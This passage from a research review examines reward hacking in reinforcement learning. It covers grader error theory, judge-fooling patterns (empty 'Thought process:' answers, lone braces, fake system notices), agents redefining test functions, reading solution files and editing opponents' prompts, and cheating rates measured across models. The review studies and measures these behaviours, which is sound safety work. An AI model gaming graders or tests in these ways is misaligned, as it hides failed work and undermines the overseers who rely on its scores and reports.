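$J$ is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that decides by coin toss or accepts everything, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

Suppose a share $p$ of the model's rollouts on a question are wrong. The average reward is then

$$q = T(1-p) + Fp = T - Jp$$

GRPO subtracts this average and divides by the standard deviation, which for rewards of 0 and 1 is $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The average advantage of a right rollout and of a wrong one are therefore

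$$\frac{T-q}{\sigma} = \frac{Jp}{\sigma} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{F-q}{\sigma} = -\frac{J(1-p)}{\sigma}$$

The gap between the average advantages of right and wrong rollouts is $J/\sigma$. If $J$ is positive, right rollouts get a positive advantage on average and wrong ones a negative advantage, so training makes right answers more common. If $J$ is negative, both signs flip and training makes wrong answers more common. If $J$ is zero, the updates cancel on average.

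In a simple model with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, the share of wrong rollouts changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. One factor of $p(1-p)$ arises because the model must produce both kinds of answer before a comparison can teach it anything. The other converts a change in the log-odds of a wrong answer into a change in its probability. Learning is therefore slow on questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

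Take a model that names the right president on the Citibank question in one rollout out of five, so that $p = 0.8$. Averaged over many groups, four different judges would give these advantages:

| Judge | $T$ | $F$ | $J$ | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | +2.00 | −0.50 |
| Lenient | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.65 | −0.16 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
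| Misleading | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.16 | +0.04 |

The lenient judge accepts half of all wrong answers, and most of the answers it accepts are not Madison (40% of all rollouts, against 18% that are accepted and are Madison). Training on its verdicts still improves the model, but at about a third of the speed.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python problems, where test programs can serve as a nearly perfect grader. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 10,239 problems and flipped the grader's verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model solved 12.8 percent of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

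| $J$ | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Right answers rejected (%) | Solved after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 0.0 | 50 | 50 | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 60 | 50 | 0.2 |

The sign of $J$ had the predicted effect, with an abrupt change at zero. Training with a grader slightly worse than a coin toss destroyed nearly all the model's ability to solve the problems.

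The theory also predicts that noise changes only the speed of learning, so a model with a poor but useful grader will eventually catch up. The experiment can't confirm this, because the runs ended while the noisy ones were still well behind. The prediction assumes no penalty for drifting from the starting model. With such a penalty, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower $J$ reduces accuracy at that point.

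At $J = 0.3$, the grader that rejected 70 percent of right answers did slightly better than the one that accepted 70 percent of wrong ones. The formula for the gap suggests why. For a model that solves 13 percent of problems, $J/\sigma$ is about 1.6 with the strict grader and 0.7 with the lenient one, because the strict grader's rewards are rarer and so stand out more. Rad and colleagues link the result to how fast errors disappear late in training, but their formulas give the lenient grader the advantage at that stage.

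### When the model can learn to cause the errors

Zhao and colleagues' judge accepted "Thought process:" far more often than an ordinary wrong answer, so its errors were not random, and the model could cause more of them by writing those words. The judge's error rates and $J$ change as the model changes. Rad and colleagues' equation allows for this, but they kept the rates fixed in their experiments.

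In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied grader errors by adding them to a perfect grader. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using versions of the grader that each accepted one kind of wrong answer as well as correct ones. One version accepted any response that contained the word "Certainly". Accuracy rose for a while but stalled below the level reached with the perfect grader. Another version accepted any response that contained the word "python", and accuracy collapsed almost to zero. Gupta and Joshi give final accuracies of 85.6 percent with the perfect grader, 64.3 percent with the "Certainly" version and 0.6 percent with the "python" version.

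The models learned to produce the rewarded word along with the kind of text in which it usually appears. When "Certainly" was rewarded, they opened politely and then did the arithmetic, mostly correctly. When "python" was rewarded, they wrote a program instead of calculating, had no way to run it, and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure the effect of this accompanying text by averaging the advantage that a perfect grader would give to responses containing the word. If the average is negative and the word is common before training, rewarding it leads to collapse. If the average is positive, the model's accuracy tends to stall instead. Rare words with a negative average mostly disappeared.

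A grader with fewer errors can do more harm. Egashira and colleagues first had a grader accept any answer within a set distance of the correct sum, and accuracy stalled. They then had it accept near misses on only one side of the correct sum, halving the range of wrong answers it passed. The result was worse, especially for the larger model, probably because the reward pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low. Measuring the error rate or $J$ before training would not have shown which grader would do more harm.

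Using a perfect grader for one step in ten was mostly enough to stop accuracy from stalling, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it for one step in two. Even then, the models usually kept producing the rewarded word alongside correct work.

### Which loophole will a model exploit first?

Real judges have several weaknesses at once, none of them planted deliberately. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) asked whether a developer could predict which one a model would exploit. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on math problems with whole-number answers, using seven different judges to supply the reward. A rule-based checker, hidden from the model, recorded which answers were actually correct.

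The usual measure of a judge is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects, which equals $(1+J)/2$. Six of the judges scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on the model's ordinary answers, so $J$ was between 0.86 and 0.98. Rad and colleagues' theory would predict almost normal training at these values, but models learned to exploit at least four of the six judges, including one that scored 0.987.

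The ordinary answers didn't include the patterns that fool a judge. Lyu and colleagues tested 14 such patterns separately, including a lone opening brace, "Thought process:", a fake system notice, and a bare claim that the answer is correct. The judge R1-Distill-Verifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.979 but accepted the brace on 63 percent of problems. Some newer judges are still fooled, including Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, which accepted the brace on 84.7 percent of problems but almost none of the other patterns.

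The wording of the judge's prompt seems to matter a great deal. With Lyu and colleagues' prompt, which left out the question, the judge Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on about 86 percent of problems, compared with 24 percent on the high-school mathematics set that Zhao and colleagues used. Leaving out the question is therefore not a dependable defence.

#### Exposure

A model can learn to use a loophole only if it sometimes produces the pattern by chance and the judge then accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates and call the result exposure. If the model produces a pattern in a share $s$ of its responses, the judge accepts it at rate $F$, and each training step uses 256 responses, then the expected number of rewarded exploits per step is

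$$256 \times s \times F$$

Only 19 of the untrained model's 174,760 responses contained one of the patterns, so the researchers planted them by first training the model to imitate 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent of the examples, and the researchers rotated these percentages between runs so that a pattern's frequency didn't depend on how readily judges accepted it.

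The model exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. In 6 of the 12, that was also the pattern the judge accepted most often, and in 2 it was the pattern the model produced most often.

The planted patterns made up a large share of the examples in these runs, about a quarter. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns per run, which together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples. They chose each pair so that one pattern was more common and the other was more acceptable to the judge. The table shows one run for each pair.

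| Judge | Pattern | Model produces it (%) | Judge accepts it (%) | Exposure per step | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.13 | 61 | 3.33 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Claim that a proof exists | 0.59 | 90 | 1.35 | Never |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Lone brace | 2.46 | 69 | 4.33 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | "Thought process:" | 0.66 | 86 | 1.46 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Claim that a proof exists | 1.40 | 90 | 3.23 | 60 |
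| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Fake system notice | 1.87 | 30 | 1.43 | Never |

In all six runs, the pattern with the higher exposure was exploited first. In the main runs, each exploited pattern had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before exploitation began. Exposure measures how quickly a pattern is rewarded at the start, so if exploitation begins after a roughly fixed number of rewards, the pattern with the higher exposure will be exploited first. Exploitation in the six runs took only 0.62 to 0.73 times the number of steps predicted from the main runs, though all six results fell within the range that the researchers had recorded beforehand.

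Exposure is less useful for predicting what happens next. In the run with the lone brace, "Thought process:" had replaced the brace by step 300. Once most responses in a group are braces, the average reward is close to the judge's acceptance rate for braces, so only a pattern the judge accepts more often can still become more common. Fixing one loophole may also just lead the model to another. In four runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected one pattern outright, and the model exploited another pattern each time. Exposure correctly predicted the new pattern in three of the four runs.

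#### Why only hard questions led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues sorted the problems by how often the untrained model solved them in eight attempts. The hard set had problems it solved once or twice, and the easy set had problems it solved five to seven times. All 12 runs with exploitation used the hard set. On the easy set, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not lead to exploitation.

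GRPO's comparison within groups explains most of this. Suppose one of five rollouts on the Citibank question consists only of the words "Thought process:" and the judge accepts it. If the other four name the wrong president, the empty answer gets an advantage of +2, the same as the correct answer, James Madison, would have gotten. If three of the others are right and one is wrong, the empty answer gets only +0.5.

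At the start of the actual runs, the judges that could be fooled accepted 19 to 23 percent of responses on hard problems and 61 to 67 percent on easy ones. An accepted exploit was therefore worth about 2.6 times as much on the hard problems.

Rejected exploits also matter, because training reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the average response in its group. A pattern accepted 61 percent of the time gets an average advantage of about +1.0 when the judge accepts 21 percent of responses, and about −0.1 when it accepts 64 percent. On easy problems, honest attempts receive more reward on average. The hard and easy sets also came from different mixtures of sources, which may explain part of the contrast.

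#### How far this carries

The experiment used one small model, 300 training steps and 14 known patterns. A larger model might find loopholes not on the list. More importantly, the researchers had planted the patterns. Three control runs without planting, on the hard set and with the judge that was easiest to fool, showed no exploitation. The results therefore show which loophole comes first once a model produces several at a noticeable rate, but not how often an ordinary model reaches that point.

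Training can collapse without deliberate planting. Zhao and colleagues report no planting in the run that collapsed. Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu in which 5 of 10 runs on a mathematics set collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that the judge accepted. Retraining the judge on the tokens it had wrongly accepted prevented the collapses, but a new search found other tokens that the retrained judge accepted between 9 and 31 percent of the time.

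### An agent that swamped its judge with code

Tool-using agents can find less obvious tricks. *Gaia2* is a benchmark from Meta in which an agent operates a simulated phone with apps for email, chat, contacts and a calendar. In its search tasks, the agent can read without limit, and the grader checks only the message that gives the user the answer, using a language model to compare it with the reference answer.

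*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) used this grader as a reward for reinforcement learning, and the agent began to put increasingly complex code into its messages. In the paper's example, the agent had to find the contact with whom the user has the most calendar events. Its message announces the result and continues with a long series of nested template conditions, but never names anyone. The judge accepted it. Without the code, the message would presumably have failed for lack of an answer, so this is reward hacking.

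The fix was to have the judge also check the message's style, using the same check for every task. Froger and colleagues write that this stopped the exploit and prevented further ones, but give no figures.

They also tested their full grader on 450 hand-labelled attempts. The grader checks most details by fixed rules, such as whether the agent replied to the right email, and uses a language model only for free text. Of the attempts it accepted, 99 percent were successes, compared with 53 percent when a language model received all the criteria in one prompt and judged the whole attempt. Limiting what the language model judges makes the grader more accurate. But the attempts came from agents running the benchmark, apparently not from one trained to score well on this grader, so the 99 percent doesn't measure how well the grader resists exploitation.

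### Wrong programs that pass the tests

A grader can also reward many wrong answers without the model learning to exploit it. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied MBPP, a set of short Python problems with only about three tests each. Another project has added roughly a hundred more tests per problem, and these reject many programs that pass the originals. Zhang ran five pairs of 400-step training runs on the same 250 problems, each starting from a copy of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. In each pair, one run used the original tests as the reward and the other used the added tests. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the hypothesis and the analysis before collecting the data.

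The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On problems held back from training, though, the model trained on the strong tests led by only 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75. Scoring on those problems used the same kind of added tests as that model's training, which should if anything have widened its lead.

This seems hard to reconcile with the collapses described above, because the errors aren't random. The same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time. But the share of rewarded programs that were false positives was already at its long-run level in the first steps, and it didn't grow. The untrained model produced the same wrong outputs, and Zhang thinks training selected these existing mistakes and didn't teach the model new ways to exploit the tests.

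It probably also matters that the wrong programs share no common pattern. A judge can accept a lone colon as the answer to thousands of questions, so each reward makes the model more likely to give that answer to any question. But a buggy program that passes the weak tests for one problem is useless on the next. In the largest category of false positives that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different.

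The added tests used to check the grader can also be wrong, so some of the supposed errors weren't errors. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that these tests rejected and confirmed real bugs in about 48 percent of them.

The problems where the grader would most often reward wrong programs were easy to identify before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the added ones. Ranking the problems by this count correlated at 0.80 with ranking them by false positives rewarded in training. Two other models, with 1 and 1.3 billion parameters, gave similar results on the main questions. These results don't rule out that a larger model, or one trained for much longer, would find a general way to exploit the grader.

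### What remains in dispute

The studies that Gupta and Joshi review differ on how much grading error training can tolerate, which Gupta and Joshi attribute to the kind of error. Lv and colleagues randomly flipped the rewards on 40 percent of questions, and a 7B Qwen model still reached 72.0 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 percent without the errors. In *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with mistakes that the model itself tends to make, so training rewarded those mistakes.

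That explanation accounts for much of what happens, but not all of it. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when only 30 percent of the rewards were flipped. With both error rates at 30 percent, $J$ is 0.4, so the theory predicts slower learning but no collapse.

#### Right answers that the grader rejects

False negatives are widely seen as the safer kind of error, and Egashira and colleagues' results support that view. They had a grader reject every correct answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other model inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual.

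In practice, a grader's mistakes can do more lasting harm. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses that a rule had rejected, which found that 38.5 percent were correct. When the researchers had a small language model recheck rejected answers, final accuracy rose from 51.8 to 54.5 percent. If a grader rejects one way of writing an answer, a model can learn to write it another way, but this doesn't help when the reference answer is wrong. For example, if the stored year for the first Curious George book is wrong, the model can't earn a reward by giving the right year, however it writes it.

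Replacing a rule with a judge may exchange one kind of error for the other. On one set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule rejected 10.4 percent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2 percent of right answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones. That puts $J$ at about 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the judge. The pattern isn't universal, as one reward model accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong answers and rejected 39.2 percent of right ones.

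Researchers also disagree about which error to reduce first. Plesner and colleagues advise developers to prioritise precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, while Rad and colleagues advise them to look at $J$, which counts both kinds of error equally. A more accurate grader can improve the trained model very little. The verifier xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify on fixed answers, but using it as the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

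#### Errors that come together

The theory of random errors assumes that the grader's verdicts are independent. Xin (2026), as summarised by Gupta and Joshi, found that a rule's failures cluster by question, with an intraclass correlation of 0.53 across eight rollouts. By the standard formula, eight such verdicts provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Some of the clustering may reflect question difficulty.

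Clustered errors can do less damage in GRPO than scattered ones. If the grader rejects all eight rollouts on a question, the model learns nothing from them, but rejecting only some of the correct rollouts trains the model away from good answers.

Judges also tend to share their mistakes, which limits how much it helps to have several of them vote. In a study by Kohli (2026), nine leading models made such similar errors that their combined vote was worth about two independent ones. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap to nine independent judges. Another method did better on most benchmarks and neutralised two of the empty answers from Zhao and colleagues' list. According to Gupta and Joshi, neither has been tried as the reward in reinforcement learning.

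## How is reward hacking measured in tool-using models?

A rising reward can mean that the model is learning the task or that it has found a loophole. Exposure can help forecast which loophole a model will find first, but measuring how often it cheats requires information from outside the reward. Researchers get this information from a more accurate score kept out of training, loopholes that software can monitor, tests of released models, and the model's written reasoning.

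Most of these measurements concern files, code or access permissions, not answer matching. An agent that overwrites a test file leaves a record of it, but the final answer "James Madison" is the same whether the agent did the research or took a shortcut.

### A second score that training never sees

Lyu and colleagues used a hidden checker, and Zhang added tests, to compare the reward with a more accurate score. Even the more accurate score usually has errors, as Zhang's audit showed. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* by choosing a task for which a program can compute the truth exactly.

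The task is to explain access decisions. A policy allows or blocks each request based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so a program can compute every decision and the features that determined it. A set of features is sufficient if it determines the decision regardless of the other features. A minimal sufficient reason is a sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed.

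The model states the decision and cites the features behind it. Let $E$ be the cited features, $m$ a minimal sufficient reason, and $M$ all the features that belong to at least one such reason. Precision and recall are

$$P = \frac{|E \cap M|}{|E|} \qquad\text{and}\qquad R = \max_{m} \frac{|E \cap m|}{|m|}$$

The true reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, minus deductions for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. In one rollout, a trained model cited eight features when three were enough to determine the decision. If those three were the only minimal reason, precision was 3/8, recall was 1 and the true reward was about 0.55.

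Arunkumar and colleagues then built seven graders, each faulty at one stage, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each. They also scored every rollout with the exact reward, but didn't use those scores in training. The table shows one run per grader. The true reward was measured on 96 decisions under policies that the model hadn't trained on, and it was 0.731 before this training.

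| Grader | Fault | Grader's own score, end of training | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.932 | 0.838 |
| Outcome only | Checks only the word "allow" or "block" | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| Recall only | Ignores surplus features | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| Noisy | Misreads whether the model cited a feature, 15% of the time | 0.515 | 0.678 |
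| Coarse | Can't tell related features apart | 0.961 | 0.844 |
| Outdated | Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.619 | 0.875 |
| Language model | Claude Haiku picks out the cited features | 1.000 | 0.865 |

Four runs ended with a perfect score from their own grader, but the explanations improved only in the run with the language-model grader and got worse in the other three. The reward curves alone wouldn't have distinguished these cases. Small differences in the last column mean little, though, since a second run with the exact grader reached 0.905.

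Under the sufficiency grader, the model learned to pad its explanations, citing 6.0 features per explanation early in training and 7.5 at the end. The model trained on the exact reward went from 5.3 to 3.9. Padding is the same trick as naming every president under cover match, so this result carries over well to answer matching. The recall-only grader has the same gap as cover match, since neither penalizes extra items.

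The outcome-only run failed from a lack of training signal rather than reward hacking. Nearly every rollout gave the right verdict, so the scores within a group were equal and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. This is less likely with search questions, which the models in earlier sections often got wrong. The noisy grader did about as much harm as the sufficiency grader, but the scores it gave also fell, so a developer would have noticed.

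#### Predicting the damage

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues showed each grader pairs of explanations and counted how often it scored the worse one higher, with ties counting as half. This selection error was 0.504 for the outcome-only grader, no better than a coin toss, 0.208 for the sufficiency grader and 0.030 for the coarse one. They define damage as the true reward lost in comparison with training on the exact reward, and they fitted

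$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps in which the scores within a group differed. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for graders that score too high on average and 0.77 for graders that score too low. The sufficiency run had $u = 82/150$, which gives a predicted damage of about 0.21. The measured damage was 0.20. For the outcome-only run the formula predicts only about half of the loss.

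Those constants were derived from runs that had already finished, and they did not fit other runs. In ten further runs of the sufficiency grader, with different software, hardware and two different models, the damage was always positive but smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original two runs. Graders that scored too high were again more harmful for a given selection error. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the smaller damage, including numerical precision and the number of trainable weights, but none accounted for it. A developer could use the method to identify a dangerous grader, but not to predict how much harm it will do.

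A hack can also go undetected under a true reward. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested the padding model on real access policies, it still cited nearly every feature, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. Its combined score was the highest of any model they compared, because citing everything lowers the score only a little on those policies.

#### Text and code

The reward in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) is closer to answer matching, since it comes from a program that checks text. The benchmark IFBench adds conditions to a request, such as including exactly five numbers, and the program checks only those conditions. DeepSeek V4 Pro met the five-number condition by replying "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and got full credit. Three language models rated that reply 2.00 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for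 the answer DeepSeek gave without the condition.

Yoon and colleagues trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on this kind of check. Averaged over five set-ups, the score for meeting the conditions rose from 27.0 to 44.9 percent, while the quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96. The rating came from a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which also makes errors, but it was not used in training, so the models could not learn to exploit them. When the researchers added a small bonus for responses that the starting model rated plausible given the request alone, the two scores were 34.6 percent and 4.59. Answer matching would probably cause a smaller drop in quality than the plain reward did, because exact match checks whether the response answers the request and this program did not.

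For code, a hidden set of tests can serve as the second score. *Steering RL Training* trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on programming problems and left a loophole in the environment. The prompts never suggested cheating, but they mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution, and the model could redefine that function in its own code. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09 percent of responses. After 200 training steps, it replaced the function and failed the real tests in about 79 percent of responses.

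In another 14 percent of responses, the trained model replaced the function although its program was correct. Hidden tests alone would count these responses as honest successes. By the test used earlier, the replacement gained nothing, since the score would have been the same without it. But it shows that the model had learned to use the loophole whether or not it needed to. For a search agent, the equivalent of a hidden test would be a check that the answer depends on the evidence. The diagnostics of evidence use provide only part of that check.

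### Loopholes that software can watch

Researchers can log what an agent does with a known weakness even when no true score exists. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, analysing logs and speeding up programs. The models had a command line, Python and files but no network. Thaman says the weaknesses copy common practice, such as keeping grading material in a folder the agent can read, and weren't specially planted. Software recorded every command and file access, then applied fixed rules to label exploits.

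In one task the agent had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the folder, found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader, and copied them in two calls. The answers were right, so comparing them with the reference would have given full marks.

Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same loopholes. These are the shares of runs with an exploit:

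| Model | Standard tasks (%) | Harder tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o1 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3-mini | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.4 | 15.2 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
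| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

These models are well behind current ones, so the comparisons matter more than the rates. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining data. According to Thaman, V3's later training relied mainly on imitation, while R1-Zero's consisted of reinforcement learning from the base model. R1-Zero exploited loopholes far more often in all four kinds of task. Thaman treats this as strong evidence of an association but not a clean test, because everything after pretraining differed. R1-Zero may have exploited loopholes more often because of its reinforcement learning, or because it lacked V3's training in following instructions.

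The lowest rates are also less reliable than they appear. Each model attempted ten six-step instances of each kind of task, or 60 steps per kind, so the smallest rate above zero for any kind should be about 1.7 percent. Yet V3's published rates by kind run from 0.4 to 0.8 percent. The 35 chained tasks per model are too few to explain the discrepancy. The gap between 0.6 and 13.9 percent is large enough to remain even if the 0.6 figure is somewhat off.

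#### Closing the loopholes

Thaman then hardened the environment by restricting file access, protecting the grading code, checking each step and randomising intermediate results. Across all models, the exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while task success barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. The 6.5 percent is above the 4.6 percent average of the standard rates in the table, so it probably covers a different mix of tasks. When o3 had no access to the folder of precomputed answers, it solved the log task without an exploit.

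This result is encouraging for anyone designing a training environment, including one for search, where a developer can keep reference answers out of the document collection. But hardening removes opportunities to cheat and may leave the model just as ready to do so. The low rate also includes only exploits that the rules can recognise. Thaman checked 100 runs by hand and found three false alarms among the 50 flagged runs and no missed exploits among the 50 unflagged ones. A sample that small can't rule out exploits in a few percent of unflagged runs.

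#### Planting the loophole on purpose

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, made detection more certain by planting the loopholes themselves. Their benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, adds a simulated file system to text games such as Wordle. Some games have a hidden file with the solution, and some have a bug in visible source code. In two-player games, a file may reveal the opponent's instructions or let the agent insert text into them. Software flags the exact action that uses each loophole.

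Each model played five series of three games in every environment. The table shows the share of series with at least one hack:

| Model | Reads the solution (%) | Exploits the bug (%) | Reads opponent's prompt (%) | Edits opponent's prompt (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 36.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
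| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 11.0 | 44.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.8 |
| o3 | 29.1 | 35.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8 | 40.0 | 31.4 | 2.9 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 | 8.0 | 34.3 | 31.4 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 12.0 | 50.0 | 28.6 | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5 Codex | 23.6 | 40.0 | 26.5 | 2.9 | 23.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 10.0 | 28.0 | 60.0 | 5.7 | 25.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3 | 32.0 | 25.7 | 0.0 | 28.5 |

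How often a model exploits one loophole poorly predicts how often it exploits another. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but exploited the bug in more than a quarter of its series, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did roughly the reverse in two-player games. A single average therefore depends heavily on which loopholes the designers planted. The bug column also covers only five games, or 25 series per model, so a rate of 36 percent has a standard error of almost 10 percentage points.

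In separate experiments, most models hacked more as the games got harder, which agrees with Thaman's result. Telling models not to hack reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. In series of ten Wordle games, models often took several games to find the solution file, but after using it once, they nearly always used it again.

The method flags actions without detecting intent, so an agent that opens the solution file while looking around is counted as hacking even if it then ignores the contents. It also misses any exploit that Roth and colleagues didn't plant. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) extends the method to realistic command-line and coding tasks and tests whether a warning in the prompt also prevents exploits that the warning doesn't mention.

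The same method would suit search training. A researcher could plant a page listing benchmark questions with their answers, then count how often agents open it. *EchoSpec* also plants passages, but they contain false claims, so they test whether agents believe what they read rather than whether they cheat.

### How often do current models cheat?

The broadest recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026. Its cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. It covers 20 models, including these:

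| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

Faisal (2026) reports a broad definition of "cheating" in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. It includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent met its target and caused harm, but this is very different from gaming a reward that compares answers. The cheating rates therefore don't measure how often the same models would pad an answer or guess.

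The intervals are also wide. Faisal gives 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, so its ranking among models with similar scores is uncertain, though its difference from Grok 4.7 is clear. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, which means outsiders cannot check whether they would call the same behaviour cheating.

Other testers also find cheating in strong models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports it in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, agents search simulated systems for hidden strings, and a run counts as cheating if the agent uses a workaround or a prohibited action instead of the intended route. All five models cheated at least sometimes. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports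 a rate of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4.

#### The rate depends on the instructions

*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) shows that the wording of a test can greatly affect how a model behaves. OpenAI's Astra played a strong chess program in a test of "your ability to play chess". It used a chess engine in all 20 attempts, won 19 and drew one, and never disclosed the engine in its final output. Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a definition that said the decisions must come from the model's own thinking. In five attempts, Astra read the definition, used no engine and lost.

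Five games is a small sample, but a drop from 20 out of 20 to none out of five is hard to attribute to chance. The first 20 runs may not have been cheating, since a model could reasonably count its tools as part of its ability. The model's failure to mention the engine fits that interpretation less well. It is similarly unclear whether search agents that answer from memory are cheating.

#### Agents in groups

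Nearly all of these tests run one agent at a time. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated.

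Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection, as 34 percent of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected it. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent also cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen nothing. A low cheating rate for a single agent may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for a team. These cheats got work past automated checks. Nobody has shown that habits such as hedging answers would spread in the same way, though they might if search agents share notes that include the trick.

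### Answers found online

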